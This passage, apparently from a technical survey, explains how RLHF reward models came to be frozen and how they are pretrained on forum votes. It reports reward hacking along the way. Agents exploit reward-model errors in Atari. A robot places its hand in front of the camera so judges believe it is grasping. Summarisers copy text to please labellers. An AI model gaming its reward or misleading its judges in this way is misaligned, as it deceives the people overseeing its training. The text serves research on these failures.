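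The Atari collapses may have had another cause. Those agents did learn to earn a high predicted reward, but in an unintended way. This looks more like exploitation of an error in the reward model than a lack of guidance. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two failures are the same phenomenon.

Their other main experiment is closer to the Atari case. It uses a 20 by 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favours staying in the inside room. The sampler spends most of its time there, so the labels contain little information about the outside room, and a single reward network sometimes scores an outside cell higher than any inside cell. The relearner then heads for that cell. With single networks, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

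McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks on different resamplings of the comparisons and averaged their scores. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed. Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes where they have no data, even when they agree elsewhere. If five errors of equal size were fully independent, their average would typically be about 2.2 times smaller ($\sqrt{5}$), and a false peak would be less likely to exceed the true reward inside. The errors are not fully independent, since the networks learn from overlapping data, and averaging does not remove an error that all five share.

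These results depend on the environment. In a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, McKinney and colleagues found that extra sampler training did not noticeably hurt the relearners, even though one measure of distance from the true reward got worse after 400,000 steps. They warn that the fixes that worked in small experiments may not be the right ones at a larger scale.

### Fixed rewards that worked

Other experiments from the same period show that a reward learned entirely in advance can work if the judged behaviour is varied enough. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward to ranked demonstrations using the same Bradley-Terry formula, then trained a policy on it with no further feedback. For the robot tasks, they took demonstrations from successive stages of another agent's training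 and kept only the worse ones. The resulting policies, on robot tasks and Atari games, often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that static feedback fails. Christiano and colleagues' early labels and Brown and colleagues' demonstrations were both fixed in advance, and both showed worse play than the final policy's. But demonstrations ranked from bad to less bad show the direction of improvement, and a network can extrapolate in that direction. Clips from an untrained Pong player contain almost no examples of scoring, so they give a network little to extrapolate from. Brown and colleagues also had help from ranking the robot demonstrations by true score, averaging five reward networks, and keeping the simulator's standard penalty for excessive force alongside the learned reward.

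A more direct answer to the loophole problem is to look for loopholes before the agent does. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first ran random policies to learn a model of how the environment behaves. They then used that model to invent trajectories $\tau$ that maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a judgement of the trajectory would be and $p$ is its probability under the learned model. They used four versions of $J$. One is the reward model's own prediction, so the search turns up behaviour that the reward model thinks is excellent, and a judge can mark it down if it isn't. The others look for behaviour that the model scores very low, is unsure about, or has seen nothing like. The weight $\lambda$ keeps the trajectories plausible. If it is zero, they can become incomprehensible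 to the judge, and if it is too high, the search misses the interesting cases.

The judge labels these trajectories, the reward model retrains, and the cycle repeats until the judge is satisfied. An agent then trains on the reward. In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with older comparison methods failed 75% of the time. The method is close to the 2016 idea of an adversarial reward function, except that the adversarial search finishes before the agent starts. But the judges in these experiments were simulated, and the method needs a good model of the environment, which is much harder to get outside simple simulations.

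### The case for online feedback

Before either of those studies appeared, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had recommended, based on the Atari and robot results, training the reward model online, in parallel with the agent. The reward model can then adapt to the situations the agent now reaches, and the user can correct exploits as they appear. Ideally, the agent would help decide when it needs feedback, for example when the reward model is uncertain, because constant supervision would take too much human effort.

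They called the supporting experiments preliminary. They also didn't think online feedback was enough, because it can only respond to behaviour that has already happened, which is too late if a cooking robot has used a poisonous ingredient. For such cases they recommended feedback on behaviour the agent has never tried, which Reddy and colleagues later implemented.

Online feedback also lets the agent influence its own reward, but most of the Atari experiments could not reveal this problem. They used synthetic labels, computed from the true score by a program that no agent could mislead. Freezing the reward in these tests could therefore reduce accuracy but could not help by preventing manipulation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which made human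 judges watching the video think it was grasping. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could gauge depth.

The robot need not have planned to deceive anyone. Its training favoured whatever the judges approved of, and the trick looked like success to them. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced the trick. Freezing the reward model beforehand would have kept the judges' approval of the trick out of the robot's training, although a frozen model trained on similar video might also have scored the trick as a success.

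Honest human judges can also teach the wrong reward. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced synthetic labels with human ones in Pong and Breakout, the judges prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Dropping the ball was then sometimes worthwhile because it led to an easy hit on the restart. Updating the reward model throughout training did not fix this, because the new labels had the same bias.

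### From small networks to language models

The reward models in the early experiments were tiny. The Atari ones had at most a few hundred thousand parameters, in four small convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, followed by a layer of 64 units. They started from random values and learned everything about the game's goals from a few thousand comparisons. Reward models for chatbots have billions of parameters and start from a network that has already learned from a large amount of text. Leike and colleagues thought such prior knowledge might make users' intentions much easier to learn, but also noted that networks can fail in ways that people don't expect, however much labelled data they have. The Atari work offers little evidence either way. Ibarz and colleagues tried reusing parts of an image-recognition network in the reward model, but this only slightly reduced the number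 of labels needed, and only on a few games.

A chatbot's starting policy is also different, because it can already write sensible replies before reinforcement learning begins. People compare replies of roughly that quality, so the Pong failure, in which the judges had seen almost no competent play, is unlikely to recur in such an extreme form. The same is true of the HalfCheetah failure, because a chatbot rarely starts from random behaviour under a reward fitted to experts.

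Exploitation of the kind seen in Hero and Private Eye is more likely to carry over to language models. It requires only that the reward model overrates some behaviour and that training can reach that behaviour, and neither condition depends on the size of the network. But the figure of fifty million Atari steps can't be used to estimate how long a language model can safely train against a fixed reward, and a chatbot has no game score that would visibly collapse when the reward goes wrong. Developers of language models nevertheless came to freeze the reward model during each training run.

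## How the frozen reward model became standard for language models

OpenAI's early work on language models did not start with frozen rewards. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book in a set style, either cheerful or vividly descriptive. In the other two, it summarised news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs. The team included Christiano and Amodei, whose earlier robot and Atari experiments had produced evidence against static feedback.

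### Online labels did better, and the team gave them up

Ziegler and colleagues expected distribution shift as the policy moved away from the original model, so in their online runs they kept collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline runs, they collected all labels on the original model's outputs and kept the reward model fixed. They then asked labellers to compare the policies.

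| Task | Labels per run | Preferred the online policy | Preferred the offline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries.) Freezing the reward model barely hurt the results on style tasks, perhaps because a language model has already learned a good deal about cheerfulness and needs few labels to bring it out. It seemed to matter for summaries, and the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

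It is hard to tell how much online data collection mattered, because repeating a training run with human labellers is expensive and the results vary a lot between runs. On Reddit posts, for example, an online policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels are unlikely to have made the policy worse, so chance can probably move these figures by about ten points. The online policy beat the offline one 64% of the time, which is 14 points above an even split.

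Another fault of the online policies was that they mostly copied. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in their summaries came straight from the source, and on Reddit posts 71% did. Labellers still preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and nobody had told the labellers to penalise it, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were also using it as a quick test of accuracy. When two of the researchers judged the same four outputs, they chose the same one about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time (random choice would give 25%).

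They blamed the online set-up for their failure to catch this. Labels had to come back quickly, so by the time a check exposed a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from their answers. The set-up was also hard to build and debug. Labelling, reward training and policy training ran as one interleaved system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find the fault.

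They proposed working in batches as a compromise. The developer collects labels on the current policy's outputs, trains the reward model on them, and then trains the policy "with r frozen", where $r$ is the reward model. The developer can then collect another batch from the new policy and repeat the process, so the reward model is fixed only during each run.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adopted this plan for Reddit summaries, with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The paper describes this as moving "entirely to the offline setting", which is confusing because the 2019 paper used "offline" to mean that people labeled only samples from the original model. In the 2020 work, the last reward model was trained partly on summaries from policies that had been trained against the previous reward model.

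The slower pace left time to train labellers, answer their questions in a shared chat room, give them feedback and dismiss the least accurate ones. In most batches the researchers also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting, and found little change. On one set of comparisons labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2019 one, because labellers were choosing between two summaries rather than four.

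The policies improved too. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries. This shows that a reward model frozen during each run could be good enough, but not that freezing works better than updating. Between the two papers, OpenAI changed the size of the models, the labelling procedure and parts of the training algorithm as well as the timing of the labels, and Stiennon and colleagues did not run an online version for comparison.

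### The pipeline, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general instructions in 2022. Their InstructGPT models started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of internet text but had no particular tendency to do what a user asked.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good replies to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this. All the later steps start from the resulting policy.

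Next, labellers compared replies to 33,000 prompts, which came from labellers and from users of OpenAI's earlier models. Most of the replies came from policies trained only with supervised learning, and some came from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning.

The developers then build the reward model from a language model. They replace the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on the comparisons, as described earlier. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on the choices of the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of these choices correctly, not far below the 73% rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

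Finally, the policy trains against the frozen reward model. In each episode, it receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets one score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely, in small steps. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A reward model makes this much training practical because people don't have to score every reply. In the 2020 summarisation work, the reward model scored a million summaries per run, while the whole project collected about 65,000 human comparisons.

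OpenAI used one reward model of 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size, up to one of 175 billion, about 29 times the size of the reward model. Labellers still preferred the largest policy's replies to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest policy by reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and such large gains from so little computation made the method easy to copy.

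### The penalty that keeps the policy near the data

The reward in this last stage is not just the reward model's score. Write $\rho$ for the starting policy, $\pi$ for the policy in training, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the reply. All three projects used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm compares how likely the two policies are to write this reply. It is zero if they are equally likely to, and positive if training has made the reply more common. Its average over the replies that $\pi$ writes is the KL divergence from the starting policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. So on average the policy earns its score minus $\beta$ times its distance from where it began. (InstructGPT added another term, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, because reinforcement learning had damaged some of its other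 skills.)

Distance from the starting policy matters because most of the replies that labellers compared came from that policy or something close to it, so replies that it would almost never write are mostly absent from the reward model's data. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model has seen, and to encourage variety so that the policy doesn't settle on a single kind of answer. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy wrote strings of exclamation marks and repeated words such as "easily".

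Suppose a reward model scores a plain summary, A, at 2.0 and an oddly worded one, B, at 2.5. The starting policy is a million times as likely to write A as B, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value used in the 2020 project. Training has since made A about 150 times as likely as it was at the start, and B as likely as A.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| $\log(\pi/\rho)$ | 5.0 | 18.8 |
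| Penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Reward after the penalty | 1.75 | 1.56 |

B has the higher score but the lower reward, so further training makes it less common relative to A. It won't disappear altogether, because the penalty on B shrinks as B becomes rarer. The process settles when every reply has the same reward after the penalty, since until then the policy can gain by moving probability from one reply to another. Setting that reward equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives the form that Ziegler and colleagues state for the best possible policy,

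$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the example, B's extra half point multiplies its odds by $e^{0.5/0.05}$, or about 22,000. B started out a million times less likely than A, so A is still about 45 times as likely as B.

The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$. At 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the same half point is worth a factor of about 72 billion, and B wins easily. Half a point may mean different things in different reward models, so this doesn't show that InstructGPT had the weaker penalty in practice. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ automatically during training to hold the policy at a chosen distance from its starting point, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. The final summarisation policies in 2020 ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points.

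An average of 18 nats means that a typical summary has become tens of millions of times as likely as before. This increase accumulates from small changes at each token. The summaries were up to 48 tokens long, and over 45 tokens, 18 nats comes to 0.4 per token, so each token is on average only about one and a half times as likely as it was.

The penalty doesn't measure quality. If B in the example had really been the better summary, the penalty would have held it back just the same. It also does little about a flaw that the starting policy already shows often, because the policy can be rewarded for that flaw without moving far. The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes by limiting everything the policy can learn. If the penalty is weak enough, the policy still overoptimizes, as happened in the 2020 project.

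### The reasons the papers give

The first reason these papers give for freezing the reward model is label quality. Ziegler and colleagues considered poor data the main limit on their results and thought online collection had made the data worse. Stiennon and colleagues present the move to large batches as a way to improve the data. The second reason is that a developer can train, test and repair a frozen reward model without touching the rest of the system.

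Money played a less direct part in the choice to freeze reward models. The 2020 project needed thousands of hours of labelling, and reinforcement learning for its larger model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). But neither early paper gives saving labels as a reason for freezing, and a developer who keeps collecting batches of labels doesn't necessarily save any. Ouyang and colleagues cite computing cost and stability as reasons to use a smaller reward model. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were sometimes unstable in training, which made them a poor starting point for the network PPO uses to predict future reward. These reasons would apply whether or not the reward model was frozen.

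Ziegler and colleagues also tried letting the policy and the reward model share one network, which is close to the opposite of freezing. They did this partly to keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation. They could not make it work, because the policy trained on two million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, and no training schedule they tried suited both.

None of the three papers gives resistance to manipulation as a reason to freeze the reward, and none cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, both worked on the 2019 and 2020 projects, and Christiano also worked on InstructGPT, so they may well have had the 2016 proposal in mind. But the papers trace their method to the 2017 work on human preferences and explain the move to frozen rewards by practical problems with online labelling. On this evidence, the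 frozen reward model looks like a practical choice that happens to resemble the 2016 proposal.

The 2019 paper comes near the subject twice, though Ziegler and colleagues treat both cases as problems of measurement and quality control. It warns that the trained models "are incentivized to exploit idiosyncracies of the labeling process", as the copying policies arguably did. It also reports that in an earlier version, where labellers scored each output from 1 to 10, the scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing policy's outputs. The policy was affecting its judges in that case, though nothing suggests that it benefited.

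A policy that writes one reply and then stops has no later turn in which to benefit from having influenced someone, so there was very little feedback tampering for freezing to prevent. The slower schedule did, however, give researchers time to notice when labellers were rewarding the wrong thing.

Taking people out of the training run also makes errors easier to miss. One night, a bug in the 2019 code reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the policy was trained to produce what labellers would rate lowest. Their instructions were to give sexually explicit text low ratings, and the policy soon produced only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to halt the assembly line, but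 this only helps if someone is reading the outputs during training.

### Frozen rewards since then

By 2025 researchers were treating this pipeline as the default. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) say that RLHF typically consists of the steps above, with a reward model that learns only from the supervised policy's replies. Newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) change how the policy learns from its scores but can use the same fixed reward model. Ackermann and colleagues criticise this arrangement because the reward model grows less accurate as the policy changes. They still decide against collecting new comparisons, which they call "both costly and time-consuming". Cost had thus become an argument for leaving the reward model without new labels, though it was not the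 argument for freezing in 2019. This evidence is about the usual research set-up, and a company training a commercial chatbot may be able to afford new labels more often.

Some methods still update the reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two forms of RLHF: offline, which uses only comparisons collected in advance, and online, which can collect more during training. The batched method of 2020 falls between the two, because each run uses a fixed set of comparisons but the project as a whole keeps adding to that set.

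For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or by running code against tests. Programs were the usual source of reward for language tasks before 2019, and they often worked badly. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a learned reward model. Shared words are only a rough sign of a good summary, but passing a thorough set of tests is much closer to what a programmer wants.

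Training can also combine learned and rule-based rewards. In 2019 the learned reward scored style, while a simple rule, as static as a frozen reward model, gave −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place.

How much of the judging a program can do depends on what people ask for. Among the user prompts sampled for InstructGPT's reward model, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, which are much easier to check automatically. A test suite can't determine which of two wedding speeches is better, so for open-ended requests developers still need human judgements or a model trained on them.

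## Pretraining reward models on large preference datasets

These early reward models were trained on few human comparisons, which covered a narrow range of text. People also judge one another's writing on public websites, by voting on answers and undoing bad edits. Pretraining a reward model on millions of these judgements exposes it to far more kinds of good and bad text, so it might make fewer mistakes when a policy starts to write kinds of text that labellers have not compared.

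### Votes and edits as comparisons

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, developed this idea at the AI company Anthropic under the name preference-model pretraining. Most of their data came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the person who asked can accept one. They gave each answer a score of $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative votes overall got −1. They then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. Because of the logarithm, an answer needs roughly twice as many votes to gain a point. An accepted answer with 3 upvotes and an unaccepted one with 7 both score 3, so they would not be paired.

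Each Reddit training pair consisted of two discussion threads that differed only in the last comment, and the comment with more upvotes counted as better. The threads came only from forums judged to have good data. The Wikipedia pairs came from edit histories. When an editor undid suspected vandalism, the restored text counted as better than the vandalised version. StackExchange provided 5.8 million training pairs, Reddit 1.1 million and Wikipedia 1.4 million.

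### A starting point for the reward model

Preference-model pretraining is the second of three training stages. A language model first learns to predict ordinary text, then trains on the public comparisons, and finally is fine-tuned on the thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons that the developer collected for the task. It is then used as the reward model.

Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 proposal, also worked on this paper. But preference-model pretraining produces only a starting point, not the finished reward that reward pretraining was meant to produce. The developer can freeze the fine-tuned model or keep updating it, as Anthropic did in its next project (Bai and colleagues, 2022). Askell and colleagues wanted the extra stage to reduce the number of human labels they needed.

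Training on the comparisons alone transferred badly. It helped when there were few fine-tuning pairs, but with more pairs the model did worse than one that had skipped this stage. Askell and colleagues suspected that the model was learning trivial features, such as text length. They got much better results by also training it to predict the words of the preferred text in each pair.

The pretraining stage can use preference pairs in a ranked or a binary form. In the ranked form, the model learns that answer A beats answer B. The binary form turns each pair into two comparisons in which the text stays the same and only a label changes. A labeled "good" should beat A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" should beat B labeled "good". The binary form was more accurate after fine-tuning, by about 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

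The better results from binary pretraining surprised some of the team, since a reward model is supposed to learn a ranking. Their explanation is that StackExchange's ranking may differ from the one the developer wants, so a model that has learned it must then unlearn it. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order. Models pretrained on a slightly scrambled version of the order learned the true one quickly, but with enough scrambling they learned more slowly than a model with no pretraining. Models with binary pretraining learned about as fast as those pretrained on a moderately scrambled order.

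Askell and colleagues measured the gain in sample efficiency by fine-tuning models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven tasks: predicting which of two summaries people preferred, a test of common sense, and five tasks about ethics. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra pretraining stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs the large models still gained, but less, so much of the benefit is that public data makes up for labels the developer doesn't have.

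These accuracies come from fixed test pairs. Askell and colleagues expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve "roughly in proportion" to the reward model's accuracy, but later work gives reasons to doubt this.

### WorldPM and the limits of more votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team applied the idea at a much larger scale. They trained language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, ranking each pair by net votes and counting the asker's acceptance as one extra vote. They chose StackExchange after training separate 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. The StackExchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics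 board scored 83.3%, even though most of the test is not about mathematics.

More data helped with only some kinds of judgement. On pairs where one answer contains a planted error or drifts off topic, the test loss fell steadily at all three model sizes. On questions with checkable answers, only the largest model improved throughout. The smallest didn't improve on any of these tests, and the middle one got worse on some of the hard ones. On pairs where people or a language model judge had picked the answer they preferred, no model improved steadily.

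Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both the 72-billion-parameter model and a model that had not been trained on the forum data on three preference datasets. The table gives accuracy on one test of mathematical answers.

| Fine-tuning comparisons | Without the forum data | With the forum data |
|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| about 100,000 | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| about 800,000 | 79.4% | 83.0% |

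The gain from pretraining shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows, much as it did in 2021. Pretraining on forum votes also did not make up for a small fine-tuning set, since a reward model fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons without it outperformed one fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons with it.

They also built two 72-billion-parameter reward models from the company's own preference data, only one of which had first been trained on the forum data. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter policy, QwQ-32B, against each. The policy trained against the WorldPM-based reward model scored 64.5 instead of 56.6 on an internal coding test, 78.1 instead of 73.5 on creative writing, and 66.2 instead of 61.2 on following instructions. It gained only 2.3 points in mathematics and 1.1 on open questions, so the "4% to 8%" in the paper's summary describes three of the five internal tests. The difference was negligible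 on two of the three public benchmarks. The internal tests follow the method of Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, so the improvement partly reflects the judge model's preferences.

In another experiment, the benefit of further training depended on the judge. Wang and colleagues generated 256 answers to each prompt and had WorldPM pick the best at different points in its training. The 72-billion-parameter version peaked after 600,000 pairs on AlpacaEval but kept improving until about 10 million on Arena Hard. WorldPM had come to favor shorter answers as it trained, and Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's simply chooses the better output.

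### POLAR and judging by resemblance

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed human judgement from the pretraining stage altogether. Their method, POLAR, trains a model to tell whether two texts came from the same language model. The idea comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given earlier. Solved for the reward, it reads

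$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\rho$ the starting one. Any reward therefore amounts to a comparison between two policies. Dou and colleagues take this as a reason to teach reward models to recognise differences between policies in general, and leave until later the question of which policy people want. The formula motivates the method without proving that it will work.

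For each pretraining example, one language model continues a passage twice and another continues it once. The reward model is given one of the first model's continuations as a reference. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the first model's other continuation above the second model's. The continuations came from 184 models and training checkpoints and totaled 3.6 trillion tokens. They needed no human labels, but pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took 175 hours on 912 processors.

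To fine-tune POLAR, people rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second above the third. During reinforcement learning, POLAR scores a reply by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt, so a person or a stronger model has to supply that reference.

On tests of agreement with human preferences, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR was right 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. Training against POLAR also raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while training against a fine-tuned WorldPM reward model ten times POLAR's size raised it to 49.6.

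Some of that lead comes from the reference answers. To separate their effect from that of pretraining, Dou and colleagues trained another policy, InternLM3-8B, against reward models that lacked one or both. The policy averaged 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, fine-tuned on the same human rankings | 57.6 | 59.7 |
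| With reference answers, no POLAR pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

References added 1 to 2 points, and pretraining added another 2.4 to 3.2. With references but no pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the WorldPM reward model, which produced a score of 60.5 with this policy. The policies did more than copy the references, since training InternLM3-8B to imitate the same reference answers directly did not change its average.

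Dou and colleagues also argue that POLAR reduces the need for annotation, but this claim is harder to assess. They count WorldPM's 15 million forum pairs as labelled data, although the labels come from votes that nobody paid for. They also list about 40 million labelled samples for a rival model, Skywork-Reward-8B, although they write in their appendix that it was trained on 80,000.

### Benchmark accuracy and better policies

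The same experiments bear on the expectation of 2021 that accuracy on test pairs would predict the quality of policies. The reward models without POLAR pretraining were competitive on preference tests, yet the policies trained against them were clearly worse. Similarly, the two sizes of POLAR scored about the same on preference tests, but Llama-3.1-8B reached 56.3 with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller. (For two of the other three policies the gap was only about half a point.)

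A reward model can also do well on a benchmark and still damage a policy. *WildReward* (2026) lists a RewardBench score of 90.2% for InternLM2-Reward-20B, but when Dou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against that model, the policy's coding score fell from 70.7 to 58.6. Training the same policy against Skywork-Reward-27B, which scores 94.3% on RewardBench, lowered the coding score by four points.

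Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found a sharper mismatch in models that handle both images and text. They kept a vision-language model fixed and trained only a small scoring layer on top, which learned to rate a caption from the web above an altered version of it. Two such layers, trained on separate halves of the altered captions, tied on the reward benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting captions that describe things not in the picture. When they retrained the layer on the policy's own outputs, labelled by an automatic checker, the policy made fewer such errors and generated better images, even though the retrained layer scored lower on every reward benchmark.

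Benchmarks can miss important errors in a reward model because their pairs stay the same while the policy's replies change, and because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's replies has a certain flaw, and the reward model gives those replies one point more than all the others. A benchmark of 3,000 pairs from that policy contains 6,000 replies, and there is a better than even chance that none of them has the flaw. But if $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the flaw's odds by $e^{1/0.1}$, or about 22,000, so 69% of its replies have the flaw.

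The same arithmetic also gives the best argument for broad pretraining. If varied data halves the reward model's error from one point to half a point, the odds of the flaw grow only by a factor of 148, and it appears in 1.5% of replies. Modest reductions in error can therefore matter a great deal, but data with no bearing on the flaw leaves it in 69% of replies, even if there is a hundred times as much.

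Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward-model weaknesses policies exploit may come from too little training data, and cite WorldPM's steady progress on planted errors. This is evidence for their view, but researchers chose those errors in advance, and a policy in training can exploit errors they didn't think of. Fine-tuning the reward model into its final form also undid some of the progress. WorldPM scored about 90% on one test of planted factual errors, but its 72-billion-parameter version scored between 79% and 85% after fine-tuning on the three preference datasets.

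An experiment in the 2021 paper, run without the pretraining stage, gave early evidence that ranking models can be unreliable. Askell and colleagues trained models to tell correct Python functions from incorrect ones, generated up to 100 attempts at each function, and checked whether the top-ranked attempt was correct. A good ranking model should succeed more often with more attempts to choose from, but for some models the success rate did not rise steadily, which they call a robustness failure. Those models had trained on the output of code models much like the ones whose attempts they ranked, so unfamiliar data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

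The evidence so far suggests that broad pretraining gives better policies for the amount of reinforcement learning these teams did. None of these results shows how much further a policy could train against the same frozen model before the model's errors outweighed the gains.

### Biases and manipulation in public votes

Freezing a reward model keeps whatever bias its training judgements had. In forum votes, the easiest bias to measure is a preference for length. StackExchange voters slightly favour longer answers, perhaps because a long answer took more effort, and Wang and colleagues found that WorldPM's predictions followed length more closely than the votes did. Early in training, WorldPM predicted the vote correctly for 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs where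 the shorter answer won and stayed about the same on the others, so scale does reduce this bias. But if a developer froze a small or briefly trained model, the policy could easily raise its score by writing longer answers.

Freezing a reward model trained on old votes protects it from feedback tampering by the policy in training, but not from people who voted through several accounts at the time. Most StackExchange replies have fewer than 10 upvotes, and Wang and colleagues found that pairs separated by one or two votes were about as useful for training as pairs separated by more than ten. A couple of extra votes can therefore reverse a usable label. Reversing 1% of 15 million pairs would mean tampering with 150,000 of them, but a handful of accounts might be enough on an obscure topic with a few hundred pairs. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

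Votes can also mislead without bad intent. If a site lists popular answers first, early votes bring more readers and so more votes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a similar effect, in which an advertisement that happens to get early clicks is shown in larger type and so gets more clicks.

A developer could discard the votes that contradict an existing reward model's scores. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the RewardBench score of a model trained on Quora data rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, but with StackExchange data it barely changed. They decided against filtering because it trains the new model to reproduce the old one's preferences. As a check, they trained a model only on the StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected most strongly, and it picked the better answer on RewardBench just 16% of the time. The filter had selected pairs whose labels contradicted its own scores,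 so the new model had in effect learned the reverse of the filter's preferences, and its low score doesn't prove that the voters were wrong.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes the gentler approach of giving comparisons different weights, on the grounds that preference data is noisy and often comes from language models acting as judges. When a language model is the judge, its preferences become part of the reward, and freezing the reward model preserves them just as it preserves the voters' preference for long answers.

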